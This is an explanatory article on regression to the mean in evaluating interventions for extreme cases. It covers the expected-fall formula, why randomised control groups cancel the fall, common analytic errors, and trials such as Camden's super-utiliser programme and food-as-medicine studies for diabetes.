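# Randomised control groups and statistical correction in evaluating interventions on extreme cases

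## Why cases picked for extreme scores change without treatment

Regression to the mean is the tendency of cases picked for an extreme measurement to be less extreme, on average, when measured again. It happens to patients with high blood pressure, schools with poor results and companies with record profits, whether or not anyone intervenes. It matters most to people who evaluate interventions, because interventions tend to go to extreme cases. J-PAL's *Regression to the mean*, a guide from a research network that runs randomised evaluations of social programmes, lists typical triggers for intervention, including two or more hospital stays in six months and schoolwork below grade level. Similarly, a hypertension drug trial may admit only patients with a diastolic blood pressure of at least 95 mmHg. Cambridge University Press' *The mean side of the force* (2022) points out that such patients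 will improve on average even if the drug has no effect.

Suppose a clinic uses an imperfect test to score 1,000 people of similar age on their risk of a heart attack, then puts the 50 highest scorers on a new diet. At the next examination their average score will be lower, as it would have been on any diet. Now suppose an education authority tests a large number of disadvantaged children, picks the top 1% as the most promising and pays for extra tuition. A year later their average score may well be lower too, even if the tuition did some good. In both cases, the group's average has moved toward the average for everyone tested. The clinic may mistake this for improvement and keep a worthless diet, while the authority may mistake it for failure and scrap a useful programme.

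The 50 patients and the top 1% of children are each a selected group, meaning cases chosen because their first measurement lay beyond a cutoff or at the top of a ranking. The baseline is the measurement before the intervention, and the follow-up is the measurement after it. A before-after comparison subtracts a treated group's baseline from its follow-up and reports the difference as the effect. A control group consists of comparable cases that get the intervention later or not at all. A randomised control group is drawn from the selected group at random and is the standard remedy for the problem.

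### Selecting on a score also selects on luck

The usual model splits each measurement into two parts:

Y = U + e

Y is the measurement, U is the underlying value (roughly, the average a person would get over many measurements) and e is chance variation, which averages zero and is unrelated to U. Faulty instruments are only one source of e. Another is real fluctuation within a person. Blood pressure, for example, rises and falls during a week, so even a perfect cuff would give different readings on different days. *Effect of regression to the mean in the presence of within‐subject variability* (*Statistics in Medicine*, 1991) models this fluctuation alongside measurement error.

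A high Y can come from a high U, a high e or some of each, so picking the highest Ys also selects for people whose e was high that day. *Unbiased Confidence Intervals for Psychological Testing* notes that observed scores must correlate with their own errors, because the error is part of the score. Jerrim and Vignoles (2011), in *The use (and misuse) of statistics in understanding social mobility*, give the example of a child of exactly average ability who has a very good day and scores above the cutoff for "high ability". If tested again the next week, the child will probably score lower, because their ability will be the same but they are unlikely to have another such good day.

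Each member of the selected group likewise keeps the same U at follow-up and draws a new e. The new draws average zero, so the group's average score drops to its average U. That is usually still well above the population average, because high scorers tend to have high U. The group would fall all the way to the population average if scores were pure luck, as when every student guesses every answer on a true/false test, and would not fall at all if scores involved no luck.

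Morton and Torgerson (2005), in *Regression to the mean*, call this effect a group phenomenon. It does not predict how one person's score will change, and in any selected group some members will score even higher the second time.

Linden (2013) shows how large this change can be in *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives*. He followed the costs of health-plan members with heart disease, heart failure or chronic lung disease over two years with no chronic-illness programme running. The fifth of members who were most expensive in the first year cost an average of $20,000 to $27,000 each that year, depending on the disease, and $7,000 to $10,000 the next. A company that had sold the plan a cost-cutting programme at the start of the second year could have claimed to have cut these members' costs by more than half.

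In Linden's data, costs for the cheapest fifth rose instead, from under $300 each to between $4,700 and $8,000. Low scores also reflect luck, in this case good luck, that doesn't repeat.

### It also works backwards, and the spread stays the same

Regression to the mean works backward in time as well as forward, so it isn't something that happens to people over time. Bland (2004) illustrated this with the pulse rates of 185 students, each measured by two observers. Students whose first reading was around 60 beats a minute had second readings closer to the average. When he selected students whose second reading was around 60, their first readings were closer to the average.

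*Regression towards the mean, historically considered* (Stigler, 1997) traces the verbal, geometric and mathematical versions of the idea to Francis Galton, who discovered the effect. In 1886, Galton's *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature* compared the heights of 930 adult children with those of their parents. On average, the children deviated from the mean two-thirds as much as their parents did. Galton explained this by inheritance, arguing that a child takes partly after more distant ancestors, whose average height is ordinary, and that this dilutes the parents' tallness. But he also found that the parents of exceptionally tall men deviated only one-third as much as their sons did. Dilution by ancestors can't explain this, because parents don't inherit height from their children. Bland concludes that the phenomenon is statistical, not genetic.

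People also tend to infer that the population is becoming less spread out. Kelly and Price (2005) recount the best-known case. The statistician Horace Secrist noticed that firms with exceptional profits in one year tended to earn less in the next, while firms with very low profits tended to do better. In 1933 he published a book arguing that all companies were converging on mediocrity. Harold Hotelling pointed out the error the same year. Kelly and Price add that prominent economists have repeated it since.

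It is a mistake to track only the firms that started at the extremes, because as they move toward the average, other firms have a lucky or unlucky year and take their places. The luck terms, e, are as spread out in the second year as in the first, and the stable terms, U, have not changed, so the scores, Y, are as spread out as before.

### The size of the expected fall

The expected fall is the average change that regression to the mean alone would produce in the selected group. For a normally distributed measurement, it has a simple formula that uses the population average μ, the standard deviation σ, and the test-retest correlation ρ, which is the correlation between two measurements of the same cases with no intervention between them. In the model above, ρ is the share of the variance in Y that comes from U, so a ρ of 0.6 means that 60% of the variance comes from underlying differences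 and 40% from chance.

Start with a single person whose baseline is Y₁. The best prediction of the follow-up Y₂ is

E(Y₂ | Y₁) = μ + ρ(Y₁ − μ)

This is an ordinary regression line. Its slope is the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two standard deviations, as *A tutorial on the use of exploratory efficacy outcomes* explains for cell-therapy trials without controls. Here the standard deviations are equal, so the slope is ρ, and a person's expected distance from the average on remeasurement is ρ times their original distance.

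Next comes the average baseline of everyone above a cutoff κ. Express the cutoff in standard deviations, z = (κ − μ)/σ. The average is then μ + Cσ, where

C = φ(z) / (1 − Φ(z))

φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at z and Φ(z) is the share of the population below z. (The integral of x·φ(x) from z upward equals φ(z), and dividing by the share of people above z turns it into an average.) Putting this average baseline into the prediction equation gives an average follow-up of μ + ρCσ. The difference is the expected fall:

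Expected fall = Cσ(1 − ρ)

So the fall is larger when the cutoff is more extreme, which raises C, and when chance makes up a larger share of the measurement, which raises 1 − ρ. For a group with scores below a low cutoff, the same formula gives an expected rise.

Suppose the heart-risk clinic's score has a mean of 50, a standard deviation of 10 and a test-retest correlation of 0.6. The 50 highest scorers of 1,000 are the top 5%, so the cutoff is z = 1.645, a score of about 66.4, and C is about 2.06. The group's average baseline is therefore 50 + 2.06 × 10 = 70.6. Without treatment, its average follow-up is 50 + 0.6 × 20.6, or about 62.4. The expected fall of about 8.2 points equals the average amount that luck added to the baseline scores. About eight of the 50 will still score higher than before.

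If the diet has a true effect, the simplest assumption is that it adds to regression to the mean without altering it. *Regression toward the mean* describes a statistical test by Mee and Chua that uses this assumption to tell the two apart. If the diet lowers everyone's score by 3 points, the average follow-up score is 59.4 and the before-after comparison gives −11.2, nearly four times the true effect. If the diet instead raised everyone's score by 5 points, the comparison would still show a decrease.

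| True effect | Average baseline | Average follow-up | Before-after comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.6 | 62.4 | −8.2 |
| −3 | 70.6 | 59.4 | −11.2 |
| +5 | 70.6 | 67.4 | −3.2 |

If these were the scores of gifted children, the last row would describe excellent tuition with a disappointing record.

The formula predicts the change accurately when its assumptions hold. Linden simulated 10,000 people with average medical costs of $5,000 and a standard deviation of $1,350, selected the most expensive fifth, and repeated the exercise 10,000 times. The selected group's costs fell by an average of $1,418 when the correlation between the two years was 0.25, $945 when it was 0.5 and $473 when it was 0.75. The formula was within a dollar each time. It also comes close on Bland's real pulse data. The students with a first reading above 90 averaged 100.2 beats a minute on that reading, the class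 average was 72.6 and the correlation was 0.675. From these figures the formula predicts a second average of 91.2, and the actual average was 90.4.

The formula can underestimate the change when scores are skewed. Linden also applied it to the physical-health scores of 118 people in the control group of a health-coaching study, who filled in the same survey twice, three months apart. For the 34 people with the lowest scores, it predicted a rise of 3.4 points, but their scores rose by 8.3. A long tail of very low scores had made their baseline lower than a normal distribution would predict.

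### Which average the group returns to

The μ in the formula must be the average of the population the cases actually come from, and this makes a large difference for the gifted children. British ministers had quoted as fact a finding that bright children from poor homes soon fall behind less able children from rich ones. Jerrim and Vignoles examined this finding. In the best-known study behind it, poor children who scored in the top quarter at 22 months fell from about the 88th percentile to the 55th by 42 months and the 40th by age ten. Low-scoring children from advantaged homes climbed from the 12th percentile to the 60th.

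Poor children already score lower on average at that age. A poor child who clears the same cutoff as a rich one has therefore, on average, had more luck on the test, and the poor child's score will tend to fall further when both are tested again.

Jerrim and Vignoles tested this with 200,000 simulated children, half of them from poor homes, whose true ability never changed. A perfect test would have put 4,444 of the poor children in the top quarter. A test with an accuracy of 0.8, which is quite good, put 8,862 there, so about half of the poor children in the "high ability" group were there because of error. With much less accurate tests, the poor high scorers ended up below the rich low scorers, the same crossing that had alarmed the ministers.

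A simulation can only show that chance could produce the pattern. The original study contains stronger evidence. When the children were regrouped by their scores at 42 months, the poor high scorers did worse on the earlier test as well as the later ones. If school or home had caused the later decline, the earlier scores should not have been lower too. When Jerrim and Vignoles applied a common correction to two other cohorts of British children, the overtaking disappeared. It is still unclear how far able poor children really fall behind, and Jerrim and Vignoles call for more research on this.

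### Other changes that look the same

A before-after comparison also picks up changes unrelated to selection, which are easy to mistake for regression to the mean.

Natural recovery is a fall in U itself. People go to the doctor when they feel worst, and many complaints clear up on their own. Bland shows the scores of 140 eczema patients in a trial of borage oil, which fell over time in both the treated and the placebo groups. He calls this a classic instance of regression to the mean, but a flare-up that heals is also a recovery. Which label fits depends on whether the patient's underlying value means this month's eczema or the average over several years. Taking more than two measurements can help distinguish the two. If the chance parts are independent, regression to the mean happens entirely at the first remeasurement, whereas recovery can go on for months. In Jerrim and Vignoles's simulation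 with constant ability, scores dropped between the first and second tests and then stayed level.

In real data, the effect of selection is usually hard to separate from real change. Blanch, Escorial and Colom (2025), in *Developmental Changes in High Cognitive Ability Children*, followed British twins from early childhood to age 21. Most of the 207 children who scored above 130 at age seven later fell below that level, and the group's average settled from about age 12. The 388 who scored above 120 at age 21 had come from a wide range of earlier scores. Chance would produce both the later fall and the wide range of earlier scores. But children also develop at different speeds, and the twins took different tests at different ages, so some of the change is probably real. Blanch and colleagues read the changes as development and look for their causes in genes and family life, but the part due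 to selection has no such cause.

A trend over time changes μ for everybody. If all 1,000 people at the clinic eat better after a public campaign, the 50 will improve with the rest. Evaluators can distinguish a trend from regression to the mean by also measuring people who were never extreme, because a trend changes the whole population's average and regression to the mean does not. Regression to the mean also produces larger changes in people who started with more extreme scores. In an Australian trial in mild hypertension that Bland describes, diastolic pressure in the placebo group fell by 5.0 mmHg among patients who had started at 95 to 99, by 7.4 among those at 100 to 104 and by 9.2 among those at 105 to 109. A trend that lowered everyone's pressure equally would not produce this pattern. A placebo that worked better on sicker patients could, but Bland thinks this is unlikely, and his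 students' pulses show the same pattern without any treatment.

Being observed can also change how people behave. A patient who hears that her reading is high may cut down on salt before any programme starts, and people who know they are in a study may look after themselves better. J-PAL describes a randomised trial of a programme that gave fresh food and nutrition lessons to low-income patients with diabetes. Blood sugar improved at similar rates with and without the programme. Regression to the mean would explain an improvement in the comparison group, but the researchers also wondered whether the patients' shared health system had helped them lower their blood sugar. To tell these explanations apart, J-PAL suggests adding another comparison group that is less involved in the study.

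## How a randomised control group separates the effect from the expected fall

A before-after comparison mixes the effect of a treatment with the expected fall, natural recovery, trends and the effects of being observed. A randomised control group goes through the same changes without the treatment, so evaluators don't have to estimate each change and subtract it.

The heart-risk clinic could build such a trial into its existing programme. Staff test 1,000 people, pick the 50 highest scorers and record their baselines. A computer then randomly assigns 25 to start the diet now, while the other 25, the controls, wait a year. At the end of the year, staff test both groups in the same way and subtract the controls' average follow-up score from the dieters'.

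### Why the expected fall cancels

Let B be the average baseline of the selected group, R the expected fall and τ the average effect of the diet on the people in it. Without the diet, the group would average B − R at follow-up. With the diet, it would average B − R + τ. The expected difference between the arms is therefore

(B − R + τ) − (B − R) = τ

R is the same in both brackets because chance alone decided who went into which arm. Some of the 50 have a high underlying value and others had a high reading by chance, and nobody can tell which is which. But each person had the same probability of getting the diet, so on average the two arms contain the same mix.

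This subtraction does not require knowing R. Predicting the fall from a formula requires the population average, the test-retest correlation ρ and a roughly normal distribution, and an error in any of them makes the answer wrong. In Linden's health-coaching data, for instance, the formula predicted less than half of the actual rise among the lowest-scoring controls. Comparing those controls with equally low scorers who got the coaching would have subtracted the whole rise, whatever the shape of the distribution.

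| True effect of the diet | Dieters' follow-up | Controls' follow-up | Difference between arms | Before-after comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.4 | 62.4 | 0 | −8.2 |
| −3 | 59.4 | 62.4 | −3 | −11.2 |
| +5 | 67.4 | 62.4 | +5 | −3.2 |

R can also include changes other than regression to the mean. If some patients recover naturally, or the whole town starts eating better, the change appears in both arms and cancels out when the arms are compared. J-PAL gives a pandemic as another example. The diet does not have to work equally well for everyone, since τ is an average. But τ covers only the high scorers, so it does not measure what the diet would do for the other 950 people.

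### Changes that reach only one arm

Comparing the two arms accounts for everything true of people before randomisation and anything that later affects both arms equally. If a later change affects only one arm, its effect remains in the difference between them.

Dropout is the most common example. Suppose the fifth of the control arm with the worst scores skip the final test. The average of those who remain is then about 2.9 points too low, enough to hide nearly all of a true effect of −3. Researchers can also create the problem by removing people after randomisation. *Effect of Community Health Workers on 30-Day Hospital Readmissions* reports a trial of 573 patients at high risk of readmission, and its final analysis left out 6 who withdrew and 17 who died. Leaving out deaths is risky whenever a treatment might affect survival. Here the deaths were few and fairly even (7 with the extra support,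 10 without), so leaving them out probably changed the result little.

Spillover occurs when the treatment reaches the controls. In a diet trial, a control patient whose neighbour is on the diet may start cooking the same meals. This makes the two groups more alike and pulls the estimated effect toward zero, so a good treatment can look useless.

Unblinded assessment can make an ineffective intervention appear to work. A nurse who knows which patients are dieting may retake a disappointing measurement for a dieter but accept the same result for a control. Patients who know which group they are in may describe their health or habits more favourably. Hospital records and laboratory tests are harder to influence than questionnaires, which is one reason to prefer them as outcomes.

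### Errors that bring the fall back

A control group removes the expected fall only if the controls come from the selected group itself, and some studies take them from elsewhere. Suppose the clinic puts all 50 high scorers on a worthless diet and uses 50 ordinary patients, with scores around 50, as controls. The controls will score about 50 again, while the dieters drop from 70.6 to 62.4. Comparing the changes makes the diet appear to lower scores by 8.2 points, while comparing the follow-up scores makes it look harmful by more than 12. Clifton and Clifton (2019), in *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score*, describe both mistakes in an imagined trial of acupuncture, where the controls resemble the general population and the treated patients happen to start with worse scores.

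Another error is to test each arm's change separately, because only a test of the difference between the arms can show whether the treatment had an effect. If a diet does nothing and each arm has 25 people, both arms still fall by about 8 points, and each fall is highly significant on its own. A report that "patients on the diet improved significantly" would be true, but it would not be evidence that the diet worked. Separate tests are more misleading when the expected fall is small enough that each arm has an even chance of reaching significance. In one trial out of four, the treated arm will then show a significant change and the control arm will not, even though the treatment does nothing.

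The last error is to make the random draw before selection is complete. Suppose the clinic randomly assigns its 50 high scorers to the two arms, then retests only the dieters to confirm that they need the diet, and sends home those who now score below the cutoff. Only about eight of the 25 dieters will remain. They have scored high twice, so their underlying values are higher than the controls'. At follow-up they will average about 66 and the controls about 62, and a worthless diet will appear to raise heart risk by 4 points. Confirming high scores is sensible, but it has to happen before the draw. Clifton and Clifton likewise advise researchers to measure the baseline before they randomise.

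### How many people the comparison needs

Using a control group makes the estimate less precise. Among the clinic's top 5%, follow-up scores have a standard deviation of about 8.3, which is below the population's 10 because everyone in the group came from one end of the range. The standard error of the difference between two arms of n people is the standard deviation times √(2/n). With 25 people in each arm, this is about 2.3 points, so the clinic's estimate would have a 95% confidence interval of about 4.6 points either side. If the diet really lowers scores by 3 points, a trial of this size has about a one-in-four chance of a statistically significant result.

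A before-after comparison of all 50 patients has a smaller standard error, about 1.2, but its estimate centres on −11.2 when the true effect is −3. Adding patients would make the clinic more confident in the wrong answer without correcting the estimate.

To find out how many people it needs, the clinic can use a standard formula. Walters, Jacques and colleagues (2019), in *Sample size estimation for randomised controlled trials with repeated assessment*, give it for trials that compare average follow-up scores:

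n per arm = 2s²(1.96 + 0.84)² / δ²

Here s is the standard deviation at follow-up and δ is the effect the trial should be able to detect. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result if the true effect is δ. With s = 8.3 and δ = 3, the formula gives about 120 people in each arm. Detecting an effect half as large would take four times as many, because δ is squared.

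Only one person in 20 clears the cutoff, so clinic staff would have to test about 4,800 people to fill a trial of 240. They could lower the cutoff to test fewer people, but then they would learn about the diet's effect on less extreme patients.

### What adjusting for baseline adds

The clinic can estimate the diet's effect slightly more precisely by using the patients' baseline scores in the analysis. Randomisation makes the arms equal on average, but one arm may still start a little higher by chance. With 25 patients an arm, a gap of about a point is typical. If the dieters start one point higher, a simple comparison of follow-up scores makes the diet look about 0.6 points worse than it is, because 60% of the gap persists. Comparing changes from baseline makes the diet look about 0.4 points better than it is, because the other 40% of the gap disappears through regression to the mean and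 adds to the dieters' fall.

The usual remedy is analysis of covariance, which fits the equation

follow-up = a + b × baseline + c × group

where "group" is 1 for dieters and 0 for controls, and c is the estimated effect. The slope b shows how much of a baseline difference persists to follow-up. The analysis estimates it from the trial's own data, so again nobody has to supply a value of ρ. As Clifton and Clifton point out, comparing changes is the same as assuming that b equals 1, which it rarely does. They warn that unadjusted estimates may be biased. Over many repeated draws the chance gaps average out to zero, but a clinic that runs one trial has to live with whichever gap it got.

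Adjustment also removes some of the noise, which multiplies the required sample by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between baseline and follow-up scores among the people in the trial. Walters and colleagues calculated 464 such correlations from 20 trials that used patients' own reports of their health. The average was 0.50, enough to cut the required sample by a quarter. In a trial of exercise for shoulder pain, this reduced the number needed in each arm from 45 to 34.

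The clinic would save much less. The correlation in the whole population is 0.6, but among people who all scored in the top 5% the baselines vary much less, and the correlation drops to about 0.27. Adjustment would therefore reduce the sample only from 120 to about 112 per arm. Using the population's correlation of 0.6 with the selected group's standard deviation of 8.3 would give 77 per arm, and a trial of that size would have about 64% power, not 80%. This mistake is easy to make because published test-retest correlations usually come from people who weren't selected for high scores.

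### The Camden trial

The best-known trial of this kind took place in Camden, New Jersey. It tested a programme run by the Camden Coalition of Healthcare Providers for "super-utilisers", people with very high hospital use. Fewer than one in 200 Camden residents qualified, but they accounted for 11% of hospital spending on residents. After a patient left hospital, a team of nurses, social workers and community health workers made home visits, booked and attended medical appointments, and helped with medicines and benefit claims. *The New Yorker* had profiled the programme, its founder Jeffrey Brenner had won a MacArthur grant, and federal money had helped spread versions of it to other cities.

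The evidence behind this was limited. One study compared the spending of 36 patients before and after they joined. Another, *Effects of a Community-Based Care Management Model for Super-Utilizers* (2018), compared 149 Medicare patients in four states with similar patients outside the programme. The participants had 37% fewer unplanned readmissions, but this difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.086), nor were the differences in most of the study's other outcomes. A joint test across all the outcomes was significant. Unlike random assignment, matching patients on their records also leaves open the possibility that staff enrolled people during a crisis that the records didn't show. If so, the participants' readmissions could have been expected to fall more than their matches' even without the programme.

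The Coalition then agreed to a randomised trial, which Amy Finkelstein, an economist at MIT, and three colleagues reported in *Health Care Hotspotting* (2020). To qualify, an adult in hospital needed at least one other stay in the previous six months and at least two chronic conditions. Patients also had to meet two criteria from a list that included homelessness, drug use, mental illness, lack of social support and taking five or more medicines. Recruiters confirmed eligibility at the bedside, obtained consent and carried out a baseline survey before making the random draw on a device they could not tamper with. They enrolled 800 people between 2014 and 2017, half of whom got the programme and half the usual care.

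The main outcome was whether a patient returned to hospital within 180 days. In the programme arm 62.3% of patients did, compared with 61.7% in the control arm. After adjustment for earlier hospital use, age, sex and ethnicity, the rate was 0.82 percentage points higher in the programme arm (95% confidence interval −5.97 to 7.61). The number of readmissions, days in hospital and costs were also about the same in both arms.

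Without a control group, an evaluator comparing the treated patients before and after enrolment could have reported a large improvement, a small one or a sharp deterioration, depending on the baseline and the measure. The share with a hospital stay fell by about 38 points, from about 100% in the six months before enrolment to 62.3% in the six months after. The starting figure was that high because the eligibility rules required a stay in the previous six months. When the researchers instead used the period from 12 to 18 months before enrolment as the baseline, the share rose by 29 points. The average number of stays fell by only about 12%, from 1.72 in the six months before enrolment to 1.52 in the six months after.

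In *Did a high-profile program really slash hospital spending?* (2020), Finkelstein attributes the improvement to regression to the mean. Some of it was probably natural recovery, since admissions in both arms rose steeply before enrolment and fell quickly afterwards, as they would if people joined during a bad spell of illness. The trial can't separate regression to the mean from natural recovery, but it can estimate the programme's effect without doing so.

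### What the Camden trial left open

The confidence interval rules out a reduction of more than about 6 points, or roughly a tenth of the control arm's rate. Trials of similar programmes with less complicated patients had reported reductions of 15% to 45%, so the Camden result is clearly worse than those. But the trial doesn't show that the programme had no effect, because it was only large enough to detect a drop of about 9.6 points. Detecting a drop of 3 points, which a hospital might well think worthwhile, would have required about 4,100 people in each arm, and Camden took more than three years to enrol 800.

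The controls may also have received some of the help whose effect the trial was meant to measure. While the trial was running, the Coalition was leading a citywide campaign to get discharged patients to a doctor within seven days, and other organisations were starting their own care programmes. Camden Coalition's *Healthcare hotspotting* instead stresses that the patients were unusually complex, that the trial was too small to study subgroups, and that more of the treated patients received food assistance. The adjusted increase was 4.6 points.

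People disagreed about why readmissions hadn't fallen. Some thought coordinating care isn't enough for patients who lack housing and other basics, and Brenner told *The New York Times* that his teams were "coordinating to nowhere". Others thought the programme hadn't been carried out as planned. Staff aimed to visit each patient at home within five days and get them to a doctor within seven, but they managed both for only 28% of patients.

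Finkelstein, Cantor and colleagues tested these explanations in *The Camden Coalition Care Management Program Improved Intermediate Care Coordination* (2024) by linking 561 of the participants to their Medicaid records. In the control arm, 27% saw a doctor or nurse at an office within 14 days of leaving hospital. The programme raised this by 15.3 percentage points, about as much as programmes generally regarded as successful. Readmissions in this subsample still did not change significantly. The researchers conclude that care coordination alone, even done well, is not enough for these patients.

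This weakens the second explanation but does not rule it out. More than half of the treated patients still had no appointment within 14 days, and the interval for readmissions in the smaller sample ranges from an 11-point reduction to a 4-point increase.

Another reanalysis is more favourable to the programme. Yang, Wiest and colleagues (2023), in *Hospital Readmissions by Variation in Engagement in the Health Care Hotspotting Trial*, examined whether it helped the patients most likely to take part fully. The team, most of whom worked for the Coalition, built a model that predicted engagement from data recorded before randomisation, and applied it to both arms. Comparing the most engaged participants with all the controls would have lost the benefit of randomisation. Among the fifth of patients with the highest predicted engagement, 19% of the treated and 31% of the controls returned to hospital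 within 30 days. By 180 days, 53% and 66% had returned, and the difference was no longer significant.

This result is better treated as a lead for another trial than as a finding, because the top fifth contained only 156 people and the team examined six outcomes at several levels of predicted engagement. The team also trained the model on the treated patients alone, so it may have learned partly from chance differences in who engaged. People who keep appointments may also be less likely to return to hospital anyway. If both are true, the treated patients the model ranked highest would have been less likely to return than the controls with the same scores, even without the intervention. The team used cross-validation, which checks a model on data held back from its training, to limit this problem, but it probably didn't remove it completely.

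### Food for patients with diabetes

Joseph Doyle, one of the Camden researchers, later led the trial of free food for people with diabetes that J-PAL uses as an example. According to MIT Sloan Health Systems Initiative's *Food as Medicine*, the health system that ran the programme already had data showing that patients' HbA1c, a blood test that reflects blood sugar over about three months, had improved after they joined. But patients could only join if their HbA1c was high.

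In *Effect of an intensive food-as-medicine program on health and health care use*, Doyle, Alsan and colleagues randomised 500 people with type 2 diabetes, an HbA1c of at least 8% and trouble affording food. One group started the programme at once and the other waited six months. Participants received groceries for ten meals a week for their whole household, plus visits to dietitians and nurses, health coaching and lessons about diabetes. The programme cost about $2,000 a person.

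HbA1c fell substantially in both arms. After six months the difference between them was 0.10 points in the programme's favour, with a 95% confidence interval from a 0.46-point benefit to a 0.25-point harm. The difference was this small even though more of the treated patients had active prescriptions for diabetes drugs. For GLP-1 drugs, which lower blood sugar and weight, the figures were 50% of treated patients and 35% of controls.

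The waiting list gave the researchers a second before-after comparison. When the controls joined after six months, their HbA1c didn't fall any further. This comparison was much less exposed to regression to the mean than the first would have been, because the controls' readings had already settled and they weren't selected for a high reading that day.

The main weakness is dropout, as only 349 of the 500 had a blood test at six months. The losses were similar in the two arms, with about three-quarters of those who completed the study tested in each, which is reassuring but doesn't prove that the same kinds of people went missing. In the treatment arm, 93% of patients said their diet had improved over the past year, compared with 77% of the controls. The food may have improved people's diets, but the patients knew whether they had been getting free groceries, and this could have influenced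 their answers.

A smaller trial had a similar result. *Impact of Medically Tailored Meals on Clinical Outcomes Among Low-Income Adults* describes a pilot that gave patients with uncontrolled diabetes prepared meals, produce and nutrition visits. HbA1c fell by 0.7 points in the treatment arm and by 0.6 in the control arm. According to an editorial on Doyle's trial, quoted in AJMC's *To Improve Health, Improve Food as Medicine Programs*, the programme would have looked effective if the trial had had no controls.

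Uncontrolled studies of such programmes continue to appear. Waselewski, Waselewski and colleagues (2026), in *Hemoglobin A1c and Weight Changes Associated With Grocery Delivery and Low-Carbohydrate Education*, followed 83 people in Michigan who received $80 of groceries a month for three months. HbA1c fell by 0.7 points among those who started at 7% or more, about as much as in both arms of the pilot, and by 0.1 among those who started lower. Waselewski and colleagues suggest that patients with higher baselines may benefit more. Clifton and Clifton warn against this inference, because regression to the mean produces the same pattern when a treatment does nothing.

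Regression to the mean may not fully explain the Michigan data. The programme didn't require a high HbA1c, and the average for the whole group fell by 0.4 points. If patients had only regressed toward the group's own average, those who started low should have risen, and they didn't. The groceries may have lowered everyone's blood sugar, but so may diabetes medicines, which patients started or increased more often than they cut. Waselewski and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell without a control group.

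### Where controls confirmed a benefit

Randomised trials sometimes show that an intervention has a real effect. Tutoring usually goes to children who are behind at school, whose scores tend to rise anyway. If two tests a year apart correlate at 0.8, the expected-fall formula, applied to low scores, predicts that the lowest-scoring tenth of children will gain about 0.35 standard deviations relative to their classmates without any help. A school that compared its tutored children's scores before and after would credit all of that gain to tutoring. But in the 96 randomised evaluations that J-PAL reviewed, tutoring consistently improved learning compared with control groups, whose scores would have had the same tendency to rise. J-PAL also says that Homebase, a programme for people at risk of eviction, can reduce time spent in homeless shelters.

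Finkelstein describes a trial aimed at doctors who prescribed unusually large amounts of Seroquel, an antipsychotic. Researchers working with the US agency that runs Medicare randomly assigned these doctors to receive either strongly worded letters comparing their prescribing with that of their peers or only the agency's standard communications. The letters reduced overprescribing by 11%. An earlier randomised trial of the agency's original letters, which were about controlled drugs, had found no effect, and the researchers used that result to write a better letter.

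## Calculating the expected fall when there is no randomised control group

Many programmes have already treated everyone eligible by the time an evaluator arrives. If the heart-risk clinic put all 50 high scorers on its diet, the evaluator can still calculate how far their scores would have fallen without it and count only the rest of the fall as the diet's effect. The calculation has four steps.

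1. Estimate the population average μ and standard deviation σ from untreated people. The clinic already has these from the baseline scores of all 1,000 patients: 50 and 10.
2. Estimate the test-retest correlation ρ from untreated people who took the test twice, with the same gap as between baseline and follow-up. The clinic could use records from before the diet began. Suppose they give 0.6.
3. Predict the group's average follow-up without treatment, which is μ + ρ × (average baseline − μ). For the clinic this is again 62.4.
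4. Subtract the prediction from the actual average follow-up. If the dieters average 59.4, the estimated effect is −3.

An evaluator who knows the group's actual baseline doesn't need σ for step 3. If a published report gives only the cutoff, the evaluator needs σ to work out how far above the cutoff the group probably started.

### The prediction is a form of shrinkage

Step 3 moves the group's average baseline 40% of the way back to the population average. This is called shrinkage, and it works for individuals too. A patient who scored 75 has an estimated underlying value of 65, which is also the best prediction of her next score if nobody treats her. Stigler (1990) notes in *The 1988 Neyman Memorial Lecture* that the psychologist Truman Kelley was adjusting test scores this way by 1923.

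It may seem odd that other patients' scores should affect the estimate for this one. The statistician Charles Stein showed why they should. Take n unrelated quantities, each measured once with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1. The obvious estimate of each quantity is its own measurement, x. Stein and Willard James proposed multiplying every measurement by the same factor:

1 − (n − 2)/S

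where S is the sum of the squared measurements. Efron (2023), in *Machine learning and the James–Stein estimator*, explains that with three or more quantities this rule always has a smaller expected total squared error than the measurements themselves, whatever the true values are. So the case for shrinking many noisy scores together doesn't depend on the underlying values following a normal curve.

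Stigler explains the result with two regression lines. The line that predicts a measurement from its underlying value has a slope of 1, because the noise averages zero. An evaluator needs the line that predicts the underlying value from the measurement, which is flatter. Taking a measurement at face value means using the first line instead. With only one or two cases, both fitted lines pass through every point, so neither has an advantage.

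The clinic can estimate the factor from one round of testing if it knows how noisy the test is. The scores have a variance of 100. If 40 of that is noise, the factor is 1 − 40/100, or 0.6, the same as ρ. This method, called empirical Bayes, uses data from the whole population to set the amount of shrinkage. It reduces the average squared error of the 1,000 estimates from 40 to 24.

Shrinking reduces the total error, but it makes some individual estimates worse. A patient whose true value is 75 will, on average, get an estimate of 65. *Reversing the Stein Effect* (Perlman and Chaudhuri, 2012) warns that statisticians who pick a target from the observed data, without reliable knowledge of the true values, lose Stein's guarantee and will probably do worse than if they hadn't shrunk at all. The average of all the measurements is a safe target, since Stigler proves that shrinking toward it also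 reduces the total error when there are at least four measurements. But it must be the average of everyone tested, because shrinking the 50 high scorers toward their own average of 70.6 would leave that average unchanged and account for none of the expected fall.

### What happens when ρ is wrong

Suppose the clinic has no repeat tests of its own and takes ρ from the test's manual, which gives 0.7. The true value is still 0.6.

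| Assumed ρ | Predicted follow-up without the diet | Estimated effect if the true effect is −3 | Estimated effect if the diet does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60.3 | −0.9 | +2.1 |
| 0.6 | 62.4 | −3.0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 64.4 | −5.1 | −2.1 |
| 0.8 | 66.5 | −7.1 | −4.1 |

Each 0.1 of error in ρ moves the estimate by about 2.1 points, two-thirds of the diet's true effect. Errors in μ matter less, because μ has a weight of only 0.4 in step 3. If the clinic overestimated the population average by 5 points, the diet would look 2 points better than it is.

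The calculation is more precise than a randomised trial with the same number of patients. All 50 patients get the diet and the evaluator compares them with a fixed prediction, so the standard error is about 1.1 points. Splitting the same 50 people into two arms gives a standard error of 2.3. But an error in ρ biases the calculation. When the squared bias is added to the squared standard error, the calculation is more accurate overall only if the clinic's value of ρ is right to within about 0.1.

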